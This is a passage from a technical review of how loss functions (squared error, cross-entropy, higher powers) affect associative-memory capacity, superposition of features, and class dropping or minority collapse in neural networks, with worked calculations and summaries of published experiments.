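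The proof that no matrix does better uses the fact that every margin is linear in W. The margin of target i over target j is the sum of the entrywise products of W and the matrix

Aᵢⱼ = (uᵢ − uⱼ)kᵢᵀ

If positive multiples of some of these matrices add up to zero, then for every W the same multiples of the corresponding margins also add up to zero, so those margins cannot all be positive. Barnfield and colleagues show that such a combination exists with probability approaching 1 when d²/(n log n) stays below 2.

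### Accepting a list of candidates

The logarithm comes from requiring the correct target to outscore every competitor. Barnfield and colleagues also study a weaker criterion, the tail-average margin, in which the correct score must exceed the average of the k strongest competing scores. This guarantees that the correct target is among the top k, which could be enough in the middle of a network, where later layers can select from the candidates.

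If k is a fixed fraction of n, the average of the top k scores stays a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean as n grows. For a normal distribution, that number is 1.75 for the top 10 per cent and 2.67 for the top 1 per cent. The number of associations can therefore grow in proportion to d², without the logarithm. The table applies the asymptotic formulas to d = 1,000.

| Criterion | Associations at d = 1,000 |
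|---|---|
| Exact output | 1,000 |
| Correct target first, outer-product memory | 13,200 |
| Correct target first, best matrix | 46,500 |
| Tail-average margin, top 1 per cent | 123,000 |
| Tail-average margin, top 10 per cent | 246,000 |

The last two rows allow a vanishing fraction of keys to fail. Their lists are also long, with 1,230 candidates in the top 1 per cent of 123,000 targets. The gain over top-1 retrieval therefore comes from retrieving less information about each key.

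### What trained memories reach

Giorlandino and colleagues found the same threshold by studying a decoupled version of the problem, in which every key has its own random set of competitors. In the original problem, all keys share one set of targets, which makes the associations hard to analyse together. Using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, they calculated a capacity of n log n/d² = 1/2, which is equivalent to d² = 2n log n. They later proved this value for the decoupled version.

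They also trained both versions with cross-entropy and the Adam optimizer, at widths of up to 500 for the original memory and 150 for the decoupled one. The two accuracy curves were nearly identical. Both memories went from perfect retrieval to many errors when the load, n log n/d², was somewhat above 1/2, so they stored more than the asymptotic formula predicts.

The excess shrinks slowly with width. In further runs at ten widths from 24 to 512, Giorlandino and colleagues searched for the largest number of associations that training could store without error. Extrapolating from widths of 180 and above gave a limiting load of 0.50 ± 0.01. This agrees well with the theory, although the extrapolation assumes that the excess falls in proportion to 1/log d.

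Barnfield and colleagues located the transition differently. They trained with cross-entropy and a very weak weight penalty, and looked for the load at which the trained matrix was largest. A smaller margin requires a larger scale to bring the loss down, so the size peaks near the point where retrieval becomes impossible. The results fit their conjecture that the threshold is more accurately

d² = n(2 log n − 3 log log n)

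with further corrections that are small compared with log log n. The conjecture predicts a slope of −3 for one measure of the deviation, and the fitted slope was −2.97. If the remaining corrections are ignored, the formula gives about 66,700 associations for d = 1,000. The estimate of 46,500 is therefore probably too low at this width, but neither group trained a memory that wide.

Trained memories outperform the outer-product rule because training raises each correct score to just above the strongest competing score. When Giorlandino and colleagues scaled each trained matrix so that the competing scores had a standard deviation of 1, the correct scores were about √(2 log n). The competing scores still followed a normal distribution, so training had not reduced them selectively.

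In the outer-product memory, the correct scores are as spread out as the competing ones, so their average has to be about twice as high, √(8 log n), for even the lowest correct score to exceed its competitors. The average in these units is d/√n, so doubling the required average at the same width cuts the capacity to roughly a quarter. Cross-entropy would be expected to produce the narrow spread seen after training, because its gradient concentrates on the smallest margins.

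### Matrices of limited rank

A network can also store associations in a product of two matrices, W = QRᵀ, where Q and R each have d rows and m columns. The rank of W is then at most m, so all its outputs lie in an m-dimensional space, and it can reproduce at most m random associations exactly.

Ranking suffers much less. Giorlandino and colleagues show that the threshold is half the share of a random matrix's total squared singular values that belongs to the m largest ones. These carry most of the total, so discarding the smaller half lowers the threshold by only about 11 per cent, to 0.447. (Giorlandino and colleagues list it as about 0.46, but their formula gives the lower value.)

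| Rank m at d = 1,000 | Threshold for n log n/d² | Top-1 retrievals | Exact outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.31 | 30,000 | 250 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 42,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 46,500 | 1,000 |

At rank 250, Q and R contain half as many numbers as a full matrix, yet the memory can retrieve about 65 per cent as many targets. For limited rank, Giorlandino and colleagues proved that the threshold is exact in the decoupled version and that the original memory can reach it. It is still unknown whether the original memory can exceed it. In their experiments at all three ranks, the two versions went from success to failure at indistinguishable loads.

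### Memories with a hidden layer

In language models, much of the work on factual recall concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that apply a nonlinear function between two weight matrices. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, constructed an MLP with m hidden neurons that works like an outer-product memory on transformed keys. For random keys and targets, its smallest margin is at least

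1 − C√(n log n/(md))

where C is a constant. The first term is the signal and the second is interference. The number of weights, which is proportional to md, takes the place of d² in the linear memory. Garcia and colleagues also give a lower limit for any kind of model. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, storing every possible assignment of n targets to n keys requires a number of parameters at least proportional to n log n.

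Target vectors in real networks are not random, and reproducing some of them exactly gives the wrong answer. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two targets in the same direction, one of length 1 and the other of length 2. Reproducing the shorter target exactly gives it a score of 1 and the longer one a score of 2, so the network selects the longer one. Reversing the output changes the scores to −1 and −2, so the network selects the shorter one. When all targets have the same length, reproducing a target exactly always gives it the highest score.

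They also tested what determines how large an MLP must be to store a set of facts. Their measure, decodability, is the smallest margin across all targets when each has its best output direction, adjusted for the lengths and distances of the vectors. It accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in size, for both constructed and trained MLPs. The largest overlap between any two targets accounted for about 44 per cent in the constructed MLPs and 10 per cent in the trained ones. This is direct evidence that the amount of overlap is a poor guide to capacity when the criterion is a correct ranking.

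A barely positive margin may be too small to use. Garcia and colleagues trained an attention layer to pick out a key from irrelevant tokens, froze it and passed its output to MLPs that already stored all the facts. Attention did not isolate the key perfectly, and the combined network made errors until the MLP's margins were well above zero. Any positive margin counts as a success in the thresholds for linear memory, so they overstate what a memory with noisy keys can hold. By the earlier estimate for a typical key, requiring a margin of half the correct score would reduce n log n to a quarter of its value.

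### Which matrix does training find?

The capacity theorems establish which matrices exist, regardless of the training loss. Barnfield and colleagues connect these theorems to training with cross-entropy. If a matrix retrieves every target, scaling it up sends the loss to zero, just as scaling up class vectors does when they rank every input correctly. A matrix that fails on even one key has a total loss of at least log 2. Minimizing cross-entropy with a vanishing weight penalty therefore finds a matrix that retrieves everything whenever one exists. For a full matrix, the loss is also convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

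*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) derives scaling laws for ordinary stochastic gradient descent and for Muon, an optimizer designed for weight matrices. Both approach the optimal scaling of d², up to logarithmic factors.

Squared error has an explicit solution, so its capacity can be estimated without training. Fitting the target vectors gives

W = UKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹

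When n is much larger than d, KKᵀ is close to n/d times the identity matrix, so W is close to the outer-product memory UKᵀ multiplied by d/n. Fitting the scores instead, with 1 for the correct target and 0 for the rest, gives a matrix close to UKᵀ multiplied by d²/n². Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor does not change the ranking of the targets. A matrix fitted with squared error should therefore retrieve about as many targets as the outer-product memory, or 13,200 for d = 1,000.

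At that size the ranking is still correct for every key, although the average squared error is 0.92 for the target vectors and 0.99 for the scores. Training with cross-entropy can reach about 46,500 associations because it can raise the correct scores that fall behind, while training with squared error uses the matrix's limited capacity to reduce the total interference.

Giving the correct scores a large weight, as Hui and Belkin did for classifiers, should recover part of the difference. If the weight is much larger than n²/d², every correct score stays close to 1 and only the competing scores vary. The largest of the n² competing scores then determines the limit, d² = 4n log n, or about 24,700 associations for d = 1,000.

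These estimates for squared error are leading-order calculations that have not been tested directly. The top-1 experiments by Nichani, Barnfield, Giorlandino and their colleagues all trained with cross-entropy, and no one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same memory with squared error.

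## Small networks trained under different losses

Nobody appears to have fairly compared the two losses on the associative memory, using the same network and data for both, but a few researchers have done so with smaller networks. They all found that a network with linear outputs, trained with squared error, does not reliably tend to share dimensions among features. It is less clear from their results why a network trained with cross-entropy does.

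### Four losses in two dimensions

Linda and Phil trained linear autoencoders to reproduce their inputs. One matrix compresses n inputs into two numbers, and a separate matrix expands them into n outputs, with no bias in either step. Three of the settings had three, four and five features with exactly one active, so the training data were the n one-hot vectors. The fourth had five features with two active. They trained five networks in each setting under each of four losses, for a total of 80.

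Linda and Phil plotted the feature vectors and judged them by eye. With one active feature, they reported these patterns:

| Loss | Three features | Four or five features |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | No clear pattern, vectors often nearly coincide | No clear pattern, vectors often nearly coincide |
| Fourth power of the error | Spread out, avoiding opposite directions as much as shared ones | Spread out, avoiding opposite directions as much as shared ones |
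| Binary cross-entropy | Spread out | Two features roughly at right angles, the rest not represented |
| Softmax cross-entropy | Spread out | Spread out |

A calculation for five features shows the same pattern. It compares the regular pentagon with an arrangement that keeps two features at right angles and gives the other three the zero vector. Both arrangements use the best readouts for each loss. The values are summed over the five outputs and averaged over the five inputs.

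| Loss | Pentagon | Two features kept, three dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fourth power of the error | 0.117 | 0.6 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 2.59 | 2.08 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0 | 0.97 |

The softmax values and the 2.08 are limits that the loss approaches as the logits grow. Squared error is the same for the pentagon and for dropping features, as the rank argument implies. The fourth-power loss and softmax cross-entropy are lower for the pentagon, while binary cross-entropy is lower for dropping features.

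The July 2026 post grew out of an experiment by Linda Linsefors, who wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2* with Lucius Bushnaq in 2025. She had used squared error to train networks that held more small circuits than they had neurons, with noise added to the input. Spreading a circuit over fewer neurons lets less noise through but makes the circuits harder to tell apart, so she expected a compromise. Instead, the networks used close to the smallest possible number of neurons per circuit. If squared error doesn't depend on how features share neurons, even a modest amount of noise can determine the arrangement by itself.

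There were only five runs per setting, but they mostly check the main contrast, which already follows from the mathematics. A bigger weakness is that Linda and Phil judged the vectors by eye, looking for ones that were far from one another and from one another's negatives. Four classes in a square fail that test because each vector is the negative of another, yet the square maximizes the smallest margin for four classes in a plane. A numerical measure of the margin would have suited cross-entropy better.

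### The fixed threshold of binary cross-entropy

Linda and Phil suggest that networks trained with binary cross-entropy drop features because this loss penalizes positive interference especially heavily. Their explanation is correct but incomplete, because the penalty depends on the sigmoid's threshold. The sigmoid gives a probability of one half at a logit of zero, so an absent feature needs a negative logit, however large the active feature's logit is. Softmax cross-entropy has no fixed threshold, and an absent class only needs a lower logit than the correct class.

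Without biases, the threshold limits how many features a plane can hold. For the loss to approach zero, readout i must be positive for feature i and negative for every other feature. Geometrically, some line through the origin must have feature i alone on one side. This is possible only if the two gaps on either side of feature i add up to more than 180 degrees. Adding up this condition over all n features counts every gap twice, which gives

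720° > 180° × n

so n can be at most three. The triangle satisfies the condition, with logits in the proportions (1, −0.5, −0.5), and longer vectors drive its loss to zero. The pentagon's neighbours have a positive overlap of 0.309, and longer vectors make their logits more wrong. Its best loss is 2.59, compared with 3.47 for setting every logit to zero.

The post calls it surprising that binary cross-entropy did not produce something more like superposition for three features. Since it also reports success with three, the remark presumably refers to four. Four features are a borderline case. If they form a square, each absent neighbour has a logit of exactly zero, and the loss approaches 1.39. The loss also approaches 1.39 if the network keeps two features and drops the other two. However, if the dropped features have very short vectors that point away from the two main features, the readouts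 of the main features can reject them. The loss can then fall towards 0.69, which is lower than the square achieves.

A bias for each output would remove this limit, because the dividing line would no longer have to pass through the origin and could cut off any single corner of the pentagon. With tied readouts at scale a and a bias of −0.655a, the correct logit is 0.345a, each neighbour's is −0.345a, and the distant ones are far below zero. At a = 20 the total loss is 0.003. Dropping three features still gives a loss of at least 1.15, so with biases the pentagon should also be the better solution under binary cross-entropy. It needs about twice the scale that it does under softmax cross-entropy, because the threshold has to sit in the middle of the gap between the two largest outputs. A third dimension could replace the biases if every feature vector had the same component along it.

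The result is therefore good evidence about networks without biases in two dimensions. It does not show that binary cross-entropy discourages superposition in general.

### Two active features

Linda and Phil describe all the embeddings as "a bit wonky" when two of five features are active. The design explains much of this for two of the losses.

Softmax cross-entropy needs a single correct class, so the training code used the position of the largest target. When two targets are both 1, PyTorch returns the first, so the network had to predict the lower-numbered of the two active features. Feature 1 was the correct answer for four of the ten possible pairs, and feature 5 for none. Because the task treated the features unequally, these five runs provide little evidence about how softmax cross-entropy handles two active features. Linda and Phil note that this loss is suited only to one active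 feature. The code could have used a target of one half for each active feature, but the pentagon cannot fit such a target when the two features are not neighbours.

For squared error, the missing biases matter more than they did with one active feature. Every input now contains exactly two ones. The average of xᵢxⱼ is 0.4 when i = j and 0.1 otherwise, so the inputs have a mean square of 0.8 along the common direction, in which all features rise together, and 0.3 along every perpendicular direction. The best two-dimensional layer keeps the common direction and one perpendicular direction, which leaves an error of 0.9. The pentagon's vectors add up to zero, so it discards the common direction and has an error of 1.4.

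Squared error therefore favors a particular arrangement of the features in this setting. The network uses half of the layer to reproduce a constant that a bias would supply without using any of it, and the tips of the five feature vectors end up on a straight line. The constant would take up a much smaller share of a wide layer, so this setting is a poor guide to wider ones.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

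The compressed-computation task, in which a network computes 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, requires more than storage. In their survey, Shi and colleagues treat storing many features and computing many functions as separate problems. They note that for some families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

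The first version of the model, which Braun and colleagues published in 2025, used squared error and seemed to succeed. Its loss was lower than a network could reach by computing 50 of the functions and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, by Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), traced the advantage to a flaw in the setup. The model had a residual connection, a path that carries the input around the neurons and adds it to their output. The inputs passed through random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so this path mixed them slightly. The effect was the same as changing the target from ReLU(x) to

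ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M couples each input to the targets of others. The advantage grew with the size of M and vanished without it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and then varied the exponent of the loss, an idea from a comment by Bushnaq. They trained ten networks at each exponent. Each input is zero with probability 0.98 and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1, so two inputs are active on average. To measure how evenly a network treats its features, they divided the standard deviation of the per-feature error by its mean. A network that computes half the features perfectly and ignores the other half scores 1.

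| Exponent of the loss | Spread of the error across features |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 |
| 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.028 to 0.046 |

The spread varied by at most 0.003 between runs, so chance cannot explain the gap. The measure omits leakage into absent features, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot each feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive. The training loss includes this leakage, and sharing was also far better by that standard. A network that computed half the features exactly had about 28 times the fourth-power loss of the trained one. Adding a constant to the outputs of the ignored features reduced the factor only to 26.

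They also worked out how the network does this. Each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The readout is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, they moved the activations that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output.

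The best network built by hand on the same plan had 1.12 times the trained network's loss, after adjustments that reduced the overlap between codewords. Without those adjustments, the factor was between 1.7 and 2.0, so overlap still increases this loss. The trained network limits this effect by making its outputs systematically too small, which shrinks the leakage into the many absent features. The pentagon behaves the same way under a fourth-power loss, where its best readouts reduce the correct output to 0.51.

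This evidence is stronger than that from the two-dimensional runs because it includes more seeds, a numerical measure and an account of the mechanism, though it comes from a preprint about one artificial task. The error was again evenly spread in further runs at about ten times the size, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether those networks used the same mechanism.

### Sharing without softmax

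Networks trained with a fourth-power loss also share dimensions, even though that loss has none of the properties that let softmax cross-entropy approach zero for the pentagon. It fixes a target for every output, penalizes positive and negative errors equally, and rises again when the correct output is too large. The failure of squared error to produce sharing therefore cannot by itself show that sharing under cross-entropy occurs because that loss depends on margins and saturates.

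The exponent matters because it determines how heavily the loss weighs many small errors against one large one. Ignoring an active feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the loss under any exponent. A leak of 0.1 adds 0.01 under squared error and 0.0001 under the fourth power, so a hundred such leaks add as much as an ignored feature under squared error, but only a hundredth as much under the fourth power. For one-hot inputs, exponent 2 is exactly the point of balance. For three features in two dimensions, the lowest average absolute error (exponent 1) is 1 for the triangle, 2/3 for a merged pair and 1/3 for a dropped feature, which reverses the order under the fourth power. None of the experiments tried an exponent below 2, but the calculation suggests that such a loss would discourage sharing.

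Softmax cross-entropy also charges little for small leaks compared with a lost class, once the logits are large. That much it has in common with the fourth power, and it may be all that the networks need in order to share dimensions. The difference between the two losses should appear in which arrangement they favour, and four features in a plane are the clearest case. Reversing a feature vector together with its readout changes only the signs of the interference, which no even power registers. The fourth power therefore prefers to spread the lines on which the vectors lie:

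| Four features in two dimensions | Best fourth-power loss | Smallest margin at scale a |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.125 | a |
| Vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees | 0.087 | 0.293a |

Cross-entropy at a large scale favors the square. Linda and Phil observed that fourth-power networks avoid opposite directions as much as shared ones, which fits this prediction. Their observation is the most direct sign in these experiments that the two losses lead to sharing in different ways, though it is based on inspecting a few plots.

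Squared error can also produce sharing if something else favors it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the 2022 toy model with squared error and equally important features. Depending on the data and the width, the loss minimum can represent either few enough features to keep their vectors perpendicular, or more features than dimensions, with overlapping vectors and some features still missing. The ReLU in that model acts on the outputs, so it can remove some interference before the loss is computed. In the compressed-computation network, the ReLU acts on the hidden neurons and the outputs are linear, so nothing removes the interference. The claim that squared error does not produce superposition is therefore accurate for linear outputs but too broad in general.

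### Counting only the active feature

Roe and Goldstein kept squared error and linear outputs but left almost all of the outputs out of the loss. On each example one of the 100 features is the target, with a strength between 0 and 1. In their main run, where 31 features ranked first when active alone, every other feature is also present as background activity, with probability 0.95 and a strength of at most 0.1. If t is the target, the loss is

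(outputₜ − xₜ)²

Roe and Goldstein conclude that superposition does not require a nonlinear function, although they grant that the loss accounts for much of the effect. They spent about 30 hours on the project and say they are not confident in the findings.

A commenter called this task unrealistically easy, based on his group's experience with a very similar loss, but the objection can go further. If there is no background activity, the readouts are tied and the biases are zero, the target's output is its strength times the squared length of its vector. The loss is then zero whenever every vector has length one, even if all 100 vectors point the same way.

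Background activity gives some reason to spread the vectors, but not to keep them all distinct. Once the biases have cancelled the average interference, the remaining interference depends on the sum of squared cosines between the target and the other 99 vectors. This sum is 49 both when the unit vectors are evenly spaced around the circle and when 50 features share one direction and the other 50 share a perpendicular one. The loss, like squared error, therefore does not distinguish 100 evenly spaced directions from two perpendicular ones.

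The trained network therefore probably has many directions in good part because its random starting weights did, and the loss did not push them to merge. Linda and Phil warn that a network trained with ordinary squared error may likewise show something like superposition only because it started that way. Runs that begin with several features pointing in nearly the same direction could test this explanation.

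Softmax cross-entropy also has a single target, but unlike the loss Roe and Goldstein used, it penalizes two classes for having identical feature and readout vectors. The classes tie, so the loss is at least 0.693 on every example of either. Roe and Goldstein's loss is therefore a poor stand-in for softmax cross-entropy. Their experiment shows that a network can hold many distinct directions when leakage isn't penalized, but it does not show that the loss caused the network to learn them.

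### Packing in larger classifiers

Most published measurements of how densely a classifier packs its classes come from networks trained only with cross-entropy. The linear networks that Stevinson and colleagues attacked had 3 to 3.5 classes per dimension, and the image and face classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained had up to about 20. Both groups chose the number of classes and the width in advance, so their results show that the networks could accommodate these densities but do not establish a maximum.

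Neither study trained the same narrow networks with squared error. The language models in which Liu, Liu and Gore measured overlaps have no squared-error counterpart either. Hui and Belkin did compare the two losses, but many of their networks had more dimensions than classes. A direct test would be to train one classifier at several widths under both losses and record the smallest margin and how many classes still rank first. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

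## Which classes are represented and which are dropped

In most of the calculations so far, all classes were equally common, but real classes vary in frequency. Ordinary text, for example, contains "the" far more often than any rare surname. When a layer is too narrow to represent every feature well, the solution with the lowest loss may drop some features by giving them vectors of length zero. A phase boundary marks the conditions at which the best solution switches between dropping a feature and representing it.

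### The 2022 phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped this boundary for two features in a one-dimensional layer, with ReLU outputs and squared error. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the probability that a feature is active, from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The second feature could be left out, have the dimension to itself, or share it with the first by pointing in the opposite direction.

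The position of the boundary follows from comparing the losses of these solutions. Suppose each feature is active with probability p and is then uniform between 0 and 1. If the network drops the second feature, of importance I, and always outputs its average, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If the two features have opposite unit vectors and no bias, errors occur only when both are active. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, and the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. When I is at most 1, sharing the dimension is therefore better if

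p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

The boundary is at p = 0.57 when the features are equally important and at p = 0.16 when the second feature is a tenth as important as the first. The two loss curves cross at the boundary, so the lowest loss is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, and the best weights jump. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change. They found similar jumps with three features in two dimensions, where they compared dropping a feature with putting two features in opposite directions.

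They also varied the frequency of one feature in the pentagon while keeping the other four active 5 per cent of the time. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Below some frequency, two pairs of opposite vectors replaced the pentagon, and the rare feature's vector was zero.

The pentagon has only a slightly lower error than two pairs with one feature dropped. With unit vectors, no bias and one active feature at a time, its squared errors after the ReLU add up to 0.95 over the five features, compared with 1 for the two pairs. Without any adjustment, the pentagon would no longer be better if the fifth feature were about 6 per cent rarer than the others. A trained network can adjust its biases, lengths and angles, which should keep the pentagon best even when the fifth feature is somewhat rarer than that.

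### The width at which every feature is kept

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore study a much larger network of the same kind, with 10,000 equally important features. In one set of experiments, 50 features were active on average, with strengths between 0 and 2. Although all the features had the same statistics, in narrow layers they split into two groups, one with vectors of nearly equal length and one with vectors close to zero. As the width grew, the first group expanded until it included every feature, at what is called the critical width.

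A feature is worth representing if the error from interference is smaller than the error from leaving it out. Let E be the average number of active features, and suppose all n features have vectors of similar length and n is much larger than d. The mean square of an active feature's strength is 4/3, so interference adds noise with a variance of about (4/3)E/d to each readout. Inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, so a negative bias has to remove nearly all of this noise, which requires a bias of about √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations.

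The bias also lowers the outputs of active features. Lengthening the vectors removes three quarters of the resulting squared error, which leaves an average loss per feature of about

(E/n) × (2E/3d) log(n/E)

Dropping a feature costs about (E/n) × 4/3. The two costs are of the same order when

d ≈ E log(n/E)

up to a constant factor. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the right-hand side is 265. Doubling the number of features raises it only to 300, while doubling the number that are active at once raises it to 461. The trained networks followed this scaling.

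Unlike in the small models of 2022, the fraction of represented features in these networks rose smoothly to 1. Even below the critical width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, and their loss depended only weakly on width. Above the critical width, the loss fell roughly as 1/d.

When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the networks represented the most frequent first. The critical width rose because the rarest features needed a wider layer before they were worth including. The overall loss still fell because the frequent features took up more of the layer and received less interference.

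### Unequal frequencies without a penalty

With linear outputs, squared error puts the boundary in a much simpler place. If class i has frequency fᵢ and F is the diagonal matrix of these frequencies, the average squared error without a bias is the sum of the squared entries of

(M − I)F^(1/2)

The matrix MF^(1/2) has rank at most d, so its closest approximation to F^(1/2) matches only the d largest entries. The network therefore minimizes the loss by dropping the n − d rarest classes, and the minimum loss is their combined frequency. When all classes are equally frequent, different solutions tie at a loss of 1 − d/n, but the tie breaks if the dth most frequent class is at all more frequent than the next.

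Suppose the five classes have frequencies of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. In two dimensions, dropping the last three gives a squared error of 0.45. The pentagon gives 0.60 with its usual readouts, or about 0.56 if the classes are arranged around it in order of frequency and the readouts are adjusted to match. Although its squared error is higher, the pentagon ranks every class correctly, whereas dropping three classes makes them indistinguishable from one another.

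A bias again acts much like an extra dimension. It lets the layer separate the three most common classes, so the minimum falls to 0.28, close to the combined frequency of the two rarest. In general, the minimum with a bias is the sum of the n − d smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the one-hot labels. *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under Imbalanced Data* (Liu, 2024) shows that the same eigenvalues determine which directions collapse to zero in a related model with a bias and several linear layers.

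Under softmax cross-entropy, the network need not drop any class when class frequencies are unequal. The pentagon's loss approaches zero for every class as the logit scale a grows, so the weighted average approaches zero too. If the network instead arranges four classes in a square and gives the fifth a zero vector, the fifth class's probability is at most 1/5. Its loss is at least log 5, or 1.61, so a fifth class with frequency f adds at least 1.61f to the average. The pentagon therefore has the lower loss once a is large enough, however small f is.

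The scale required grows slowly. The pentagon overtakes the square at about a = 10 if the fifth class makes up one input in a thousand, and at about a = 20 if it makes up one in a million. Frequency matters so little because a large margin m contributes about f exp(−m) to the loss. Making a class three times as common therefore has the same effect as reducing its margins by log 3, or 1.1, and this difference becomes negligible as the margins grow. (One dimension is an exception. Without biases, only the two classes at the ends of the line can rank first, so any others are lost at every scale.)

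These results describe the best solution, which training may not reach. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier work on layers wide enough for all their classes. When the layer's vectors are free to move, the maximum-margin solution gives every class the same margins, whatever its frequency. But training without a penalty is only known to approach a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem, which need not be its best solution.

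### Minority collapse

Limiting the lengths of the vectors restores the boundary between represented and dropped classes. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) treated the last layer's vectors as free variables and limited the average squared lengths of both those vectors and the class vectors. They divided the classes into a majority group with many examples per class and a minority group with few. When the imbalance exceeded a certain ratio, the minority classes all ended up with the same class vector, which they call minority collapse. The network then gives the minority classes equal probabilities on every input, so it cannot choose between them.

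The layer in this model has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, so crowding cannot be the cause. Fang and colleagues proved that the minority vectors converge as the imbalance ratio goes to infinity, and found the finite threshold numerically.

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, then found the exact threshold for a closely related model, which has penalties instead of fixed limits. Let λ_W/2 and λ_H/2 multiply the sums of the squared lengths of the class vectors and of the layer's vectors, with one layer vector per training example. If there are N examples in total and n_B in each minority class, the minority classes merge when

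N√(λ_W λ_H) ≥ √n_B

Separating the merged classes slightly means adding a new component of small size ε to the matrix of logits. This lowers the average cross-entropy by at most ε√n_B/N to first order, and it raises the penalty by at least ε√(λ_W λ_H). If the penalty rises by more than the loss falls, the classes stay merged.

The imbalance ratio alone therefore does not determine the threshold. Adding majority examples pushes the minority classes towards collapse because it increases N and leaves n_B unchanged. Doubling the number of examples in every class also pushes them towards collapse if the penalties stay fixed, because the left side doubles while the right side grows by only 41 per cent. Hong and Ling also prove that the effect of a fixed imbalance disappears as the dataset grows, provided the penalties shrink as N increases so that the left side stays constant.

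Hong and Ling tested the threshold by training a ResNet18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, with ordinary weight decay off and explicit penalties on the last layer. Five classes had 500 images each and the other five had 100. The theory predicts that the minority classes merge at √(λ_W λ_H) = 0.0033, and they did. With three majority and seven minority classes, the prediction of 0.0045 was also accurate. Hong and Ling then fixed the penalties and increased the number of majority images, and the minority classes again merged close to the predicted point. The theory was less accurate about when all ten classes merge, which happened at weaker penalties than it predicts.

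Fang and colleagues found that minority class vectors collapsed under ordinary weight decay in VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The angles between these vectors shrank to zero as the imbalance grew, and for one VGG network the transition occurred near the predicted imbalance ratio. They also report that the vectors had almost identical lengths, but they measured this at an infinite imbalance ratio, which by their definition means there were no minority examples. The training data therefore contained nothing that could have separated the minority classes.

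Another experiment kept five or six training examples in each minority class and added examples only to the majority classes. At a majority-to-minority ratio of 1,000, test accuracy on the minority classes had fallen, although their training data had not changed.

### The same threshold under squared error

Squared error has nearly the same boundary when the layer is wide and vector length carries a penalty. Hong and Ling note that the 2023 analysis by Dang and colleagues gives a separate threshold for each class, and that the argument amounts to shrinking singular values. If the loss is half the average squared error and there is no bias, the correct output for class k, which has n_k examples, is

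1 − N√(λ_W λ_H)/√n_k

or zero if this is negative. A minority class therefore disappears at exactly the penalty at which cross-entropy merges it with the others.

In Hong and Ling's first setting, with squared error and a penalty of 0.003, the output for an image's correct class would be 0.60 for majority classes and 0.10 for minority classes. At a penalty of 0.0033, the minority output reaches zero. Images from minority classes then have zero output for every class, so the outputs no longer favour a minority class over a majority one. Just above this threshold, a network trained with cross-entropy still raises the logits of the minority classes as a group for these images, and only stops distinguishing among the classes within that group.

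Dang and colleagues (2024) study cross-entropy when every entry of the layer's vectors must be non-negative, as it is after a ReLU. This restriction makes the best class averages perpendicular, with lengths that depend on class size, but a class with too few examples still collapses.

### A length penalty in a narrow layer

The exact thresholds assume enough dimensions for all the classes. The pentagon example suggests what happens when the layer is narrow and there is also a penalty. Under the earlier weight-decay penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared lengths, the penalty is 5λa for the pentagon and 4λa for the square with the fifth class at zero. The square also has larger margins for the remaining classes, but the dropped class adds 1.61f to the loss.

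If each arrangement uses its best scale, dropping the fifth class becomes worthwhile below these frequencies:

| Penalty λ | Frequency at which the two totals are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 per cent |
| 0.0001 | 0.15 per cent |

The other four classes are equally common. A distorted pentagon that gives the rare class less room would do better than the regular one, so the true boundary lies at lower frequencies. This boundary moves towards zero as the penalty weakens. Under squared error with linear outputs and no bias, by contrast, the fifth class can be dropped as soon as it is the rarest, even with no penalty.

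### Loss, output function and penalty

A shifted boundary can therefore have three different causes, and the comparisons above separate them:

| Loss and outputs | Width | Length penalty | What the best solution leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, linear outputs, no bias | d < n | None | The n − d rarest classes |
| Squared error, ReLU outputs | d < n | None | Some features, if the layer is below the critical width |
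| Softmax cross-entropy | 2 ≤ d < n | None | Nothing |
| Squared error, linear outputs, no bias | d ≥ n | Yes | Classes with too few examples |
| Softmax cross-entropy | d ≥ n | Yes | Distinctions between classes with too few examples |

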